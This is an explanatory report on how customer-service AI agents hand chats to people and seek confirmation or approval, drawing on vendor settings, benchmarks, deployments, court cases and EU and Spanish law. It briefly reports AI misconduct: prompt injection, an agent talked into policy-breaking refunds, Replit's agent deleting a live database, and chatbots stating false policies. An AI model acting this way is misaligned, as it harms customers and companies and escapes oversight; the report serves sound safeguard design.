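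The other is part of Agentforce Operations, which Salesforce released in April for back-office processes such as checking invoices. Salesforce's *Automate Your Back Office with Agentforce Operations* explains that a company can assign a task to both an AI agent, which fills in the data, and a human reviewer, who checks and submits it. Other software can start such a process, so a shop could in principle send its large refunds there, though it would still have to build the connection to the customer's chat. At launch, Salesforce (2026) expected a link to its flows to reach beta testing in May.

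Salesforce's *Top Innovations in the Winter ’27 Release* lists 15 updates and gives 12 October 2026 as the general availability date. None of them is a general setting that sends a service agent's action to an employee for approval. A list of highlights can leave out a small setting, so a buyer should check the full release notes before paying someone to build one.

### Creatio's two routes

Creatio sells software for managing customers and office processes, and its AI product offers customer confirmation and employee approval in the same menu. An administrator selects the tools that need permission and then chooses who gives it. Creatio's *Set up tool confirmation* calls these options self-confirmation and delegated approval.

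| | Self-confirmation | Delegated approval |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The person chatting with the AI agent | A designated approver |
| Default time limit | 5 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Permitted time limits | 1 to 60 minutes | 5 minutes to 24 hours |
| If nobody answers | The action does not run | The AI agent receives a refusal |

Delegated approval is the default. The customer doesn't see the approval request, but the company can have the AI agent tell her that an approval is pending. Creatio doesn't send that message in email conversations, so a customer who writes by email may hear nothing for an hour.

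Under Creatio's newer rule, an action doesn't run if the person in the chat doesn't answer a self-confirmation in time. Earlier, the request went to an employee, who could have approved, for example, a refund the customer no longer wanted.

A large refund may need the customer's confirmation and then an employee's approval, in that order so that employees don't spend time on refunds nobody wants. Creatio's menu offers one or the other. Oracle's *Employee Goal Assistant Agent* describes a product that uses both when a company has switched on approvals. An employee confirms that she wants to submit a new performance goal, and the AI agent adds it to her plan only if it is then approved.

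Creatio's settings also apply to whole tools and have no field for an amount. A shop that wants to require approval only for refunds above $500 would need two refund tools, one of them limited to refunds of $500 or less. Otherwise, an employee would have to approve every refund, even one for $5.

The enforcement mode is the default most likely to surprise a company. A new tool confirmation policy starts in "Observe", which logs calls but does not block them. Creatio recommends trying this mode first to confirm that the policy covers the right tools, then switching to "Enforce". If the administrator forgets to switch, refunds will still go out without confirmation.

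### Background runs without a user

Customer confirmation requires someone to be there to answer. Glean's AI agents, which work for employees across a company's applications, ask the user by default before creating or changing anything in another system. But some agents run when no user is present. A scheduled agent starts at a set time, and a background agent starts after an event such as a new Slack message. Glean's *Run actions without user confirmation* explains that a background run would stop at the confirmation request because no user is there to respond.

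Glean addresses this with a setting that lets such actions run without confirmation. The setting applied to a whole pack of actions, so a company that wanted to exempt just one had to create a separate pack for it. Glean's *Human-in-the-loop confirmations for write tools* describes a finer control, in which a step runs without confirmation only if an administrator allows it for the tool and the person who builds the AI agent allows it for that step.

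For newly added tools, however, the administrator's permission is on by default, so in practice the builder decides. Glean does not automatically exclude destructive tools and advises companies to do so themselves. A builder can also apply the exemption to a step in an interactive agent, where a user is present. The action then runs immediately, without showing the user a confirmation panel.

Suppose the shop has an AI agent that looks for lost parcels every night and refunds the customers. No customer is awake to confirm, so the shop could drop the confirmation, which would remove the only human check, or hold the refunds until someone is available. Glean's Agent Inbox is a feature for holding actions this way. It can notify a user that a background run is waiting and let them decide whether it should proceed.

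Employee approval suits the nightly run better because the approver is not part of the chat. The AI agent can prepare 30 refunds at 3 a.m., and an employee can decide on them at 9 a.m.

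## How reliably each safeguard is triggered

Each safeguard's trigger determines which cases a person sees. An employee can review the night's refunds in the morning only if something stopped the AI agent from issuing them, and a rep can help an angry customer only if her chat reaches him.

A fixed rule, a model's judgement or a person's request can trigger a safeguard. A rule is a condition that ordinary software checks, such as whether a refund exceeds $500. A judgement is a conclusion a model draws from the conversation, for example that the customer is losing patience. A request usually comes from a customer who asks for a human, but it can also come from a supervisor who clicks a transfer button.

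Approvals usually start with a rule the developer attached to an action, as with Agentforce's require_user_confirmation, while handoffs usually start with a judgement or a request. A rule is more predictable because software checks an amount against a $500 limit the same way every time, whereas no field in the order record shows that a customer needs a person.

Even a plain request for a human depends on judgement if a model has to recognise it. Salesforce's *When AI Agents Join the Customer Support Team*, which covers Agentforce on the company's own help site, describes customers who wrote that they needed help with their "live chat". The AI agent mistook this for a request for a human. Orbe, the Agentforce user, had customers who answered "yes" to an offered transfer that never happened. Someone on the forum blamed a trigger that responded only to explicit words such as "escalate". This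 is one person's guess about one set-up, so it illustrates how an AI agent can miss a request but doesn't show how often that happens. A button labelled "Talk to a person" would avoid both mistakes, because no model has to interpret a click.

### Exceptions to the pattern

A rule can also force a handoff. *Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) proposes a second program that watches the AI agent and brings in a person when the agent repeats the same call with the same values, for example three times, or when a task runs unusually long. In the online shop, such a rule would transfer a customer after three failed order look-ups, regardless of how the model judged her mood.

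The idea is sensible, but Xu's test of it is weak. The success rate rose from 75.8 per cent of 512 runs without the monitor to 83.6 per cent of 517 runs with it. That is 44 more successes, but only three monitored runs ended in a handoff, so handoffs can't explain the rise. The average monitored run took about a tenth of a millisecond, which is too fast for any language model, so the runs were probably simulations.

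An AI agent can also decide for itself to ask for approval. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work that people and AI agents share, includes a function the agent can call instead of deciding alone. The agent gives a reason, such as insufficient evidence or a limit on its authority, and the software passes the decision to a suitable person. The proposal suggests that companies track how often this happens, because a high rate may mean that tools are missing or policies are unclear.

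An approval of this kind can cover cases that nobody wrote a rule for. If the customer with two parcels asks for a $300 refund and it's unclear which parcel she means, the $500 rule doesn't apply, but the AI agent can still ask for approval. But it has to detect the ambiguity first, so the approval can fail in the same way as a handoff that depends on the model's judgement.

### Missed and needless triggers

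Each safeguard can fail to start when it should, or start when it shouldn't. If a needed transfer doesn't happen, the customer explains the problem with her parcel a third and fourth time to software that can't help her. If she is transferred needlessly, she waits in a queue for an answer the AI agent could have given in seconds, then takes up a quarter of a rep's capacity.

For approvals, the equivalent errors are letting a harmful action run without approval and making a harmless one wait. The shop's $500 rule allows both. If the shop owes the customer $1,840, the rule delays a refund that any employee would approve. If it owes her nothing, the AI agent could still pay her $1,840 in four refunds of $460, unless the rule counts the total for each order. The rule also covers only refunds, so it wouldn't stop the agent from sending an expensive parcel to a thief's address, which could cost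 the shop just as much.

Lowering the limit to $100 would catch more bad refunds but also delay more good ones. Those delays are a drawback in themselves, and frequent requests to approve harmless refunds can also make the approver less attentive.

A company can find many of the gaps in an approval rule before launch by listing every action the AI agent can take, noting which ones need approval and considering the worst the others could do. It can't make an equivalent list for a model's judgement about a conversation. To find out how often the model misses a customer who needs a person, the company has to test it on conversations where someone has already decided what should happen.

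### Early research on predicting handoffs

Researchers built test sets for handoff to a human before today's AI agents existed. For *Time to Transfer* (2020), Liu, Gao and colleagues used 3,500 dialogues about clothing and 4,000 about make-up from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Experts labelled each message as either normal or a point where the chatbot should hand over to a human. They marked a handoff if the customer asked for a person, received an unsatisfactory answer or expressed negative emotion, and sometimes if either side repeated itself.

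The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the labels. Besides the words themselves, it used signs of difficulty (such as length and rare words), an emotion score and a comparison with earlier messages to detect repetition. Its F1 scores were 67.2 for clothing and 69.3 for make-up, out of 100. F1 combines precision, the share of predicted handover points that were correct, with recall, the share of true handover points the network found.

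Under F1, an alarm one message early counts as a complete miss, so Liu and colleagues added a score that gives partial credit. In its simplest form, an alarm *d* messages away from the correct point scores exp(−*d*²/2*T*²), where *T* is the tolerance. An alarm one message early scores 0.61 with a tolerance of 1 and 0.95 with a tolerance of 3. With the wider tolerance, the network scored about 85 on both sets. Companies that worry more about customers' patience than about reps' time can also set the score to penalise late transfers more than early ones.

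About 92 per cent of the clothing dialogues contained at least one handover point, so they provide little evidence about false alarms in chats where nothing goes wrong.

*A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff and Service Satisfaction* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2021) presents a network trained to predict both the handover points and the customer's final rating. On new sets of 10,000 and 3,540 dialogues, it reached F1 scores of 69.2 and 65.9, compared with 66.7 and 61.1 for the 2020 network on the same data. Dialogues with later handover points tended to have lower ratings. The delay may have annoyed customers, or the difficult chats may have been longer.

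### Tests with simulated customers

Newer tests let the AI agent act as well as talk. In tau-bench and its successors, a language model plays a customer with a goal, such as cancelling a flight. The AI agent must use tools and follow the company's policy to handle the request, and in some tasks it should transfer the customer to a human.

The overall score on the original tau-bench shows little about transfers, because the benchmark mainly checks whether the database ends up in the correct state, and in some tasks the correct state is no change. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing scored 38 per cent on the airline tasks and 6 per cent on the retail tasks. An agent that immediately transferred every customer would also leave the database unchanged, so it would presumably score about the same.

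Analyses of individual errors are more useful. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which adds emotional customers to this type of test, has a fault category called "Wrong Transfer" for handing a customer to a person without cause. The customer-support test in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) penalizes the agent for ignoring a request for a handoff. A company needs both labels to measure unnecessary handoffs as well as ignored requests.

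*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) analyzes failures on a successor to tau-bench. In one failure, the agent transferred the customer prematurely instead of troubleshooting. In four others, the agent never tried the right fix. These counts are too small to establish how often agents transfer too early.

The simulated customers also cause errors. *τ²-Bench* (2025) describes chats where the customer accepts a transfer and ends the conversation before the AI agent has called the transfer function. If the task required a transfer, the agent fails even though it was about to make one. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, reports that tau-bench still contains invalid tasks, some of them impossible to solve. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated customers with real people on the same tasks and found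 that the two groups behaved differently. A high tau-bench score is therefore weak evidence that an AI agent will transfer the right customers.

NatWest, a British bank, tested handoffs to a human directly. Its AI agent questions customers who report fraud, scams or disputed payments, while a separate model monitors the chat for signs that it should stop, such as customer vulnerability or a wish to end the conversation. The customer may then get a direct phone line to a specialist team. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports precision and recall above 90 per cent in every key handoff scenario.

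Those are the bank's own figures, from a set of trigger phrases. Precision may be lower in live chats, where a far smaller share of customers may need a transfer. Suppose a model catches 90 per cent of the customers who need a person and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. In a test with 500 of each, it raises 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so its precision is 90 per cent. Among 1,000 live chats where only 50 customers need a person, it raises 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so its precision falls to 32 per cent.

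### Transfer rates in real deployments

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures from live service. It analyses an August 2024 experiment on Taobao using data from Alibaba, which employs one of the authors. The AI agent handled only standard requests, which made up about 6 per cent of the chats in the study. A worker supervised each of its chats and could take over at any time.

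Monitoring algorithms, rather than the customer or the AI agent, started the automatic transfers. One looked for language that suggested frustration, and another for requests that had moved beyond what the AI agent could handle. The researchers sorted 11,069 chats by what had started the transfer, then compared each with a similar chat that a worker had handled alone.

| What started the transfer | Share of chats | Customers who came back within 7 days | Rating out of 5 |
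|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm: request beyond the AI agent | 44.1% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Algorithm: customer's frustration | 8.6% | 6 points higher | 0.93 lower |
| Supervising worker | 12.3% | 3.2 points lower (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
| No transfer | 35.0% | No clear difference | 0.86 lower |

In total, 65 per cent of these chats went to a person, even though Alibaba had given the AI agent only standard requests. The system is two years old, so a current one might well transfer fewer. If the AI agent couldn't handle those requests, the algorithm was right to transfer them, so the transfer rate isn't an error rate. The ratings suggest that customers lost little by being transferred.

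Transfers triggered by customer frustration had the worst results. They tended to come late in the chat, after negative feeling had built up, and Wang and colleagues conclude that stepping in earlier would help. That is plausible, but the comparison can't show how much it would help. The researchers matched chats by how they began, including the tone of the customer's first message, but a chat entered the frustration group only if the customer later became frustrated. Its ratings would probably have been low even with a perfectly timed transfer.

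Any missed transfers would be in the bottom row. The customers in that row gave lower ratings but were no more likely to come back with the same problem. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the AI agent's communication style. Some of these customers may also have wanted a person and never got one, but it's impossible to tell from the ratings alone.

Salesforce reports that Agentforce had handled more than a million conversations on the company's help site by early July 2025, about ten months after launch, with resolution rates "in the 85% range". These figures don't include a transfer rate, although Salesforce says it tracks escalation levels. The remaining 15% or so isn't the transfer rate, because some customers may give up and close the window without a resolution or a transfer. Customers also choose whether to use the AI agent, so the figures may leave out those who dislike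 talking to software.

Salesforce says it transfers customers who ask for a human and those who swear or otherwise show frustration. To find the customers these triggers miss, someone has to read chats the AI agent did not hand off. Salesforce did this in the agent's first week, when there were fewer than 150 conversations and staff could go through them by hand. With 45,000 a week, a company could read a random sample instead.

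### When the AI agent decides whether to ask

The best available evidence on approvals that the AI agent requests on its own initiative comes from outside customer service. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) starts with a simple cost model in which the agent is right with probability *p*, a wrong action costs *W*, and asking a person costs *L*. Acting costs (1 − *p*) × *W* on average, so the agent should ask when this exceeds *L*, which happens when *p* is below 1 − *L*/*W*.

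If an employee's check costs the shop $5 and a wrong refund costs $20, the AI agent should ask unless it is at least 75 per cent sure the refund is correct. For a refund of $1,840, the threshold rises to 99.7 per cent, so in practice the agent should always ask. These thresholds apply if the employee always decides correctly. If employees also make mistakes, asking is worth less.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest cancelled a hotel booking. Each model predicted the decision and either acted on its prediction or referred the case to a person. The prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule in similar cases. All the models referred fewer cases when that accuracy was higher, but how often they did so varied widely. GPT-5-mini referred half its cases when the accuracy was about 53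 per cent, while the smaller GPT-5-nano still referred half at 91 per cent.

Without that information, the models had to rely on their own confidence. They overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66 per cent). An overconfident AI agent will act in cases where it should have asked a human.

Better instructions helped somewhat. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the penalty for asking, its share of correct choices between acting and asking rose from 64.7 to 75.8 per cent, and to 87.1 per cent when it also reasoned more. Further training brought another model, Qwen3.5-9B, close to 100 per cent, but it had learned to calculate the penalty from the accuracy stated in the prompt. When the researchers removed that number, which a customer's message wouldn't include, its share fell to about 84 per cent.

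An AI agent could avoid missing anything by asking about everything, so a fair test also has to count needless questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) hides obstacles in each task and gives the agent a function for asking a simulated colleague questions. Precision is the share of questions that address a real obstacle, and recall is the share of obstacles that the agent asks about. If a task has two obstacles and the agent asks 50 questions to uncover both, its recall is perfect but its precision is 4 per cent.

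The loan and hotel decisions were single yes-or-no predictions, so their percentages don't transfer to refunds. But the gap between GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano suggests that if a shop switches to another model from the same supplier, its AI agent could ask far more or far less often, even with the same instructions. A shop that relies on the agent to ask should repeat its tests after every change of model. It should also keep the $500 rule, which works the same way with any model.

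## Which risks each safeguard covers

A reliable trigger is useless if it sets off the wrong safeguard. The shop's $500 rule stops a refund of $1,840 every time, but it doesn't help a customer who got a false answer and has already left the chat.

### False statements

An AI agent can cost a customer money without taking any action. If it wrongly tells her that the shop pays for return postage, she may pay a carrier $60 to send back a heavy parcel. Nobody receives an approval request, because the agent hasn't used a tool.

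A handoff prevents a wrong answer only if a rep takes over before the AI agent replies. After that, the rep can correct the mistake if he knows about it and the customer hasn't acted on it. But a customer who gets a clear, confident answer has little reason to ask for a person, and the model usually has no sign that it should escalate. In 2025, for example, Fortune reported that the support AI at Cursor, a code-editor company, had told customers about a login rule that didn't exist. Testing the AI agent's answers against the company's policies would probably prevent more of these errors than either safeguard would.

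### Customers who are stuck or distressed

A customer who can't get help needs a handoff. HotNews.ro's *„Nu am cont. Cum să mă loghez?”* ("I have no account. How do I log in?") includes several complaints about bank chatbots that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published in 2023. One man tried to pay his credit card bill on the day it was due, but the chatbot sent him back and forth between menus and he never reached an employee. The next day he had a late fee and a late payment on his credit record. An approval couldn't have helped him, because the harm came from a payment that wasn't made on time.

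Those chatbots are older than most AI agents, but a newer system can repeat the mistake. Another man disputed a debt with a collection company where he had no account. The phone robot asked for his account details, and the chatbot told him to log in. Salesforce's sample router would also keep him from reaching a rep, because it offers one only to customers who have proved their identity.

Reaching a rep doesn't guarantee a solution either. A third customer disputed a card transaction by chat, and the rep said the bank would credit the money provisionally within 48 hours. A second rep found that the first had never opened the dispute, then made the same promise. After another 48 hours, the customer was explaining the problem to a third rep. The handoff covers this risk only if the rep can do what the customer needs.

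### Wrong and forbidden actions

Employee approval works best for a single, costly action that is right in some cases and wrong in others. Unlike customer confirmation, it can catch an action that breaks a rule even though every detail is correct, such as a refund issued before the carrier has finished its search.

The software should reject some forbidden actions automatically instead of sending them to an employee for approval. For example, if the shop never refunds money to a card other than the one that paid, the software should reject any such refund, because a busy employee might approve it by mistake.

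A handoff prevents a wrong action only if it happens before the agent acts. When a customer complains that the AI agent has cancelled the wrong order, a rep may be able to reinstate the order, but by then another buyer may have bought the last item in stock.

### Actions induced by malicious text or a deceitful customer

An AI agent reads emails, documents and web pages as well as the customer's messages. An attacker can place instructions in that text, and the model may follow them as if they came from the company. Developers call this prompt injection. A customer can also lie about what happened to her parcel.

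Customer confirmation helps against malicious text if the customer is honest and sees the real action, because she can refuse something she never asked for. It doesn't help against a customer who is lying, since she wants the action to go through. Employee approval can stop both kinds of attack if the employee checks the order or payment record instead of relying on the AI agent's summary, which may repeat the lie.

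A handoff is unlikely to start in either case. The conversation may look normal, and a dishonest customer who is getting her refund won't ask for a person.

Amla (2026), an executive at the technology services company Kyndryl, describes a customer who persuaded an unnamed company's AI agent to grant a refund against company policy and then posted a positive review. The agent began granting refunds more freely, and Amla says this was because it had observed a link between refunds and praise. An AI agent would learn this only if its developers fed the reviews back to it, so the story is weak evidence of a common problem. But it illustrates how one successful deception could lead to many bad refunds, each too small to need approval.

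### Small actions that add up

An employee who reviews refunds one at a time can judge each one sensibly and still miss a fraud. For example, ten accounts that share a delivery address might each claim $40 for a damaged item. Each claim might look ordinary, but together they are suspicious. Nobody will see the pattern unless the software counts refunds by address, pauses when there are too many, and shows the earlier refunds in the approval request.

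Volume can be a problem even without fraud. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* repeats an account that Leeron Walter, a vice president at the employee-monitoring company Teramind, gave Bloomberg. In his account, an employee of a large US retailer used AI to automate customer emails, and a mistake in the instructions sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. Thousands of them contacted customer service. Walter doesn't name the retailer, and his company sells monitoring software, so the account needs some caution.

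At that rate, the system was sending more than 50 messages a minute, far too many for an employee to approve one by one. An employee could have approved the whole batch in advance, after comparing a few messages with the customers' orders. A rule that paused the run after 100 messages would have stopped it within about two minutes. A handoff could not have prevented the emails, because the company sent them outside any conversation.

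In Walter's other example, a single action did the damage. Because of a mistaken prompt, an electronics company's flagship device was listed at an 85 per cent discount for three hours, and more than 700 customers ordered it. Requiring approval for unusually large price changes would have had a good chance of preventing the listing.

### Harm done before anyone noticed

Once an AI agent has taken harmful actions, neither safeguard can prevent them. The company then needs records that identify the affected customers, and ways to reverse the actions and stop the agent. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, list human oversight as one of ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. Others include auditability, interruptibility and least privilege, which means giving an AI agent only the access its task requires. An AI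 agent without access to a payment function can't issue a bad refund, even if no human oversees it.

Handoffs can help a company discover a problem sooner. If 30 customers tell reps about the same false answer, someone may notice, especially if the reps record why each customer made contact. The company also has to decide in advance who will investigate. In a Wharton School survey reported by Entrepreneur, more than 1,000 business leaders disagreed about who is responsible for a serious AI error. About a quarter named the employee using the tool, about a quarter named that employee's manager, and about a quarter named the risk team.

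The table assumes that the safeguard starts when it should and that the person decides well.

| Risk | Conversation handoff | Customer confirmation | Employee approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | Only if a rep takes over first, or corrects it before the customer acts | No | Only if an employee approves the message |
| Customer stuck or distressed | Yes, if the rep has the authority to help | No | No |
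| Action with wrong details | Only before it runs | Yes, if the customer can see the error | Yes, if the employee can see the error |
| Forbidden action | Only before it runs | No | Yes |
| Action induced by malicious text | Rarely | Yes, if an innocent customer sees the real action | Yes, if the employee checks the facts independently |
| Action induced by a deceitful customer | Rarely, and she may deceive the rep too | No | Yes, if the employee checks the facts independently |
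| Many small actions | Rarely | No | Only with approval of the batch or a limit on the total |
| Harm already done | No, though a rep may repair some of it | No | No |

### A false statement at Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But it also linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked two flights for about $1,640 in total, applied on 17 November and didn't get the reduction.

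The chatbot did not book a flight or issue a refund, so there was no action to approve. Air Canada's employees later rejected the refund request, so an approval rule for refunds would have produced the same result. By then Moffatt had paid full fare, which he would not have done without the chatbot's answer.

A handoff before the answer could have prevented the mistake, but Moffatt had no obvious reason to ask for one. He spoke to a rep by phone the same day, and the rep quoted about $380 for each flight. That call could have corrected the mistake only if they discussed whether he could claim the lower fare afterwards, and the tribunal found no evidence that they did.

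Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. The decision doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have used a language model, but the legal problem would be the same if it had.

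A representative acknowledged the chatbot's "misleading words" on 8 February 2023, 89 days after the chatbot gave the answer. The case therefore fits the first row of the table. It also fits the last row, because any other customer who received the same answer during those 89 days could have relied on it too.

### A damaging action at Meta

In 2026 an AI-assisted Meta support tool for locked-out users gave strangers a way into other people's Instagram accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that users could ask for a password-reset link by email. The system didn't properly check that the email address belonged to the account, so it sent links to people who didn't own the accounts. They could then log in unless the owner had set up two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

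The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) record 20,225 affected people. The true number may be smaller because, according to SecurityWeek, the real owners may have accessed some of the counted accounts. The breach began on 17 April, and Meta discovered it 44 days later, on 31 May.

A conversation handoff would not have caught this, because the person in the chat was getting what they wanted and the account's owner wasn't there. Asking the person in the chat to confirm would not have helped either. A confirmation sent to the address already on the account would have reached the owner, but some people need account recovery because they have lost access to that address.

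An employee could have stopped a reset if the approval request had shown both email addresses. But an average of about 460 accounts a day were affected, and employees would have had to check the legitimate requests too. Software is better suited to comparing two addresses. Meta says the tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in separate code, which it promised to fix before relaunching the tool. If Meta is right, the best remedy was a working check in the code, rather than a handoff or an approval step.

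Salesforce's requirement to verify customers addresses this weakness because an action must take the customer's identity from the completed verification, never from what the customer types.

Tech Times' *Instagram Hackers Get Access to High-Profile Accounts Just By Asking Meta AI* (2026) relays 404 Media reports that people who said they had lost their accounts struggled to get past automated support. They needed a handoff to a human, while the strangers' requests needed a stricter check before the link went out. Improving either safeguard would have done little for the other problem.

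### Why neither safeguard replaces the other

The argument for keeping the two safeguards separate has two premises:

1. An approval protects only against actions that the company has listed as needing one.
2. A handoff protects only from the moment of transfer.

If both are true, approvals can't help a stuck customer and handoffs can't stop what the AI agent does before a transfer, so neither safeguard can replace the other.

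Some evidence supports the first premise. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that users can't specify every permission in advance, because an AI agent discovers new subtasks as it works. They cite a system that used a language model to write safety rules and missed nearly 30 per cent of the necessary ones. However, many of the products they studied are coding assistants, which can run almost any command. Permissions are much easier to specify for a customer-service AI agent with a dozen actions.

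A company can also reverse the list, so that every action needs approval unless someone has exempted it. An action that nobody thought about would then pause automatically. In July 2025, an AI coding agent from Replit deleted a company's live database. Wang, Li and Tian attribute the deletion to settings that gave the agent too much access during development work. Under a reversed list, the deletion would have needed approval unless it had been exempted. A reversed list would also produce more requests and therefore more approval fatigue, so a company would still have to exempt harmless actions.

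Approval also seems able to prevent some false statements, because a developer can treat sending a message as an action that needs approval, as Salesforce does when sales teams review their AI agent's emails. If an Air Canada employee who knew the fare policy had to approve each of the chatbot's answers, Moffatt might never have seen the false one.

This works for email but is awkward in a live chat, where the customer waits while an employee reads every reply. A company could hold only the messages that promise money or state a policy, but it would need a model to identify them, and the model would miss some. Rejecting a false answer still leaves the customer without a correct one. If the employee writes the correct answer and keeps talking to the customer, the company has in effect added a handoff.

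Approving messages would not have helped the man with the credit card bill either. Each menu the chatbot showed him may have been accurate, so an employee could have approved every message and he would still have missed the deadline. The first premise needs rewording, because an approval can cover any operation the software can hold for review. But it still can't cover help that the AI agent never offers.

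A handoff prevents harm only after the transfer, but it may limit or repair harm that has already begun. For example, a rep can sometimes stop a parcel before it leaves the warehouse.

A more serious objection is that the company can choose when the handoff happens. The shop could have its software hand over every chat in which a refund would exceed $500. A rep would then make the decision and the AI agent would never issue a large refund, so the handoff does replace the approval for this action.

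Conversation handoff can't cover every action, because some happen outside any conversation. The shop's nightly search for lost parcels runs while customers are asleep, and the retailer's 18,000 emails went out outside any chat. When there is a conversation, the rep takes over all of it, including questions the AI agent could have answered.

A customer who has convinced the AI agent that her parcel is missing may also convince the rep, particularly if the rep is handling three other chats. The transfer then protects the shop less than the second premise suggests. An approver can make the same mistake, but the customer usually can't talk to him, and he may have more time to check the carrier's records. This is a reason to use both safeguards, and to require a second employee's approval when reps issue very large refunds.

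With these corrections, the conclusion holds for an AI agent that both talks to customers and takes consequential actions. Other agents may not need both safeguards. An agent that only answers questions may need no action approval, and one that checks invoices in a back office has no customer conversation to hand over.

### Access to a person and human involvement in decisions

Some laws give customers access to a person, while others require a person to take part in a decision. Spain's Law 10/2025 on customer service is of the first kind. According to the text in BOE (2025), Spain's official gazette, companies can't provide customer service only through bots, and customers must be able to ask for a person at any point. The employee must answer in real time and identify themselves. Companies must ensure that 95 per cent of these requests get an answer, "on average", in under three minutes.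 A customer dissatisfied with the employee can ask for a supervisor.

A handoff could satisfy this law, but an action approval could not, because the approver never talks to the customer. Some handoff designs would probably fail too, such as a bot that requires proof of identity before it accepts a request for a person. The law also forbids companies to cut off customers because the wait is long, as the "janitor" bot does with overdue chats.

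The law covers basic services such as energy, water and passenger transport. It also covers other companies that sell mainly to consumers in Spain if they have at least 250 workers, turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. Banks and telecoms companies follow their own sector's rules first. Monlex (2026), a Spanish law firm, says companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt, a year after the law took effect, although the law's preamble mentions six months. Companies must prove they comply, so they should record when each customer asks for a person and when someone answers.

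Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples of such a decision is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A refused refund would count only if its effects on the customer were comparably serious. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

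An employee's approval can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR if the employee really assesses the case and can change the result. Clicking "approve" on whatever the software recommends may not be enough. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

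Approval rules also tend to miss the decisions that hurt customers most. The shop's rule requires approval for large refunds, but the AI agent can refuse a refund without approval. If Article 22 applied, the shop would need an employee to review refusals as well. A handoff could provide human intervention after a refusal, but only if the rep had the authority to reverse it. The European Commission proposed rewording the article in November 2025, so companies should check the current text.

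Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess whether people qualify for credit. It usually wouldn't cover an ordinary refund agent. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Employee approval could meet part of this requirement by letting someone reject an output before it takes effect, but the company would also need monitoring and a way to stop the system. A handoff that starts only when a customer asks for a person would do little to meet the requirement.

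These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the dates for high-risk systems have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

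## What is lost when a conversation changes hands

A rep who takes over a chat depends on the transferred context, which is everything the software gives him about the conversation. An AI agent usually leaves the chat when it hands over, so the rep can't ask it what it meant or what it had already done. Human employees can at least phone each other, yet in the complaints about banks, one man still ended up explaining his disputed card payment to a third employee.

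### What the AI agent has when it leaves

In the earlier example of the customer with the missing parcel, it is Wednesday, the third day of the carrier's ten-day search. The $1,840 she wants includes a $40 delivery charge, which the AI agent has already refunded. The agent has also asked whether she wants only a refund or would accept a replacement, and she clicked the button for accepting a replacement.

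| What the AI agent has | In this chat | What may happen if the rep lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| The words exchanged | Her two explanations and the AI agent's replies | She explains the problem a third time |
| Stored values | The order number and the number of the missing parcel | He looks up the parcel that arrived |
| Results of actions | The $40 refund | He pays the $40 again |
| Half-finished work | A request to the warehouse for a replacement, still unanswered | He orders a second replacement |
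| Promises | An answer by 5 p.m. on Thursday | Nobody writes to her |
| Limits that apply | No refund for the parcel until the search ends next Wednesday | He refunds it a week early |
| Identity checks | She entered a code sent to her email address | He makes her prove her identity again |
| The reason for the transfer | She asked for a person | He assumes the AI agent couldn't find her order |

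A transcript covers only the first row completely. It includes the $40 refund if the AI agent told the customer about it, and it may not include the request to the warehouse. A promise is in the transcript, but only as one sentence among many, and the software probably has no field for it. Yet the customer will remember it, and the Air Canada case shows that a company can be liable for what its chatbot told someone.

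Context can go missing because the software never sends it, because a summary drops or softens it, or because the rep doesn't read or understand it. A company needs to know which of these happened, because a longer summary won't help a rep who already has too much to read, and training reps won't recover a value the software didn't send.

### Context that never reaches the rep

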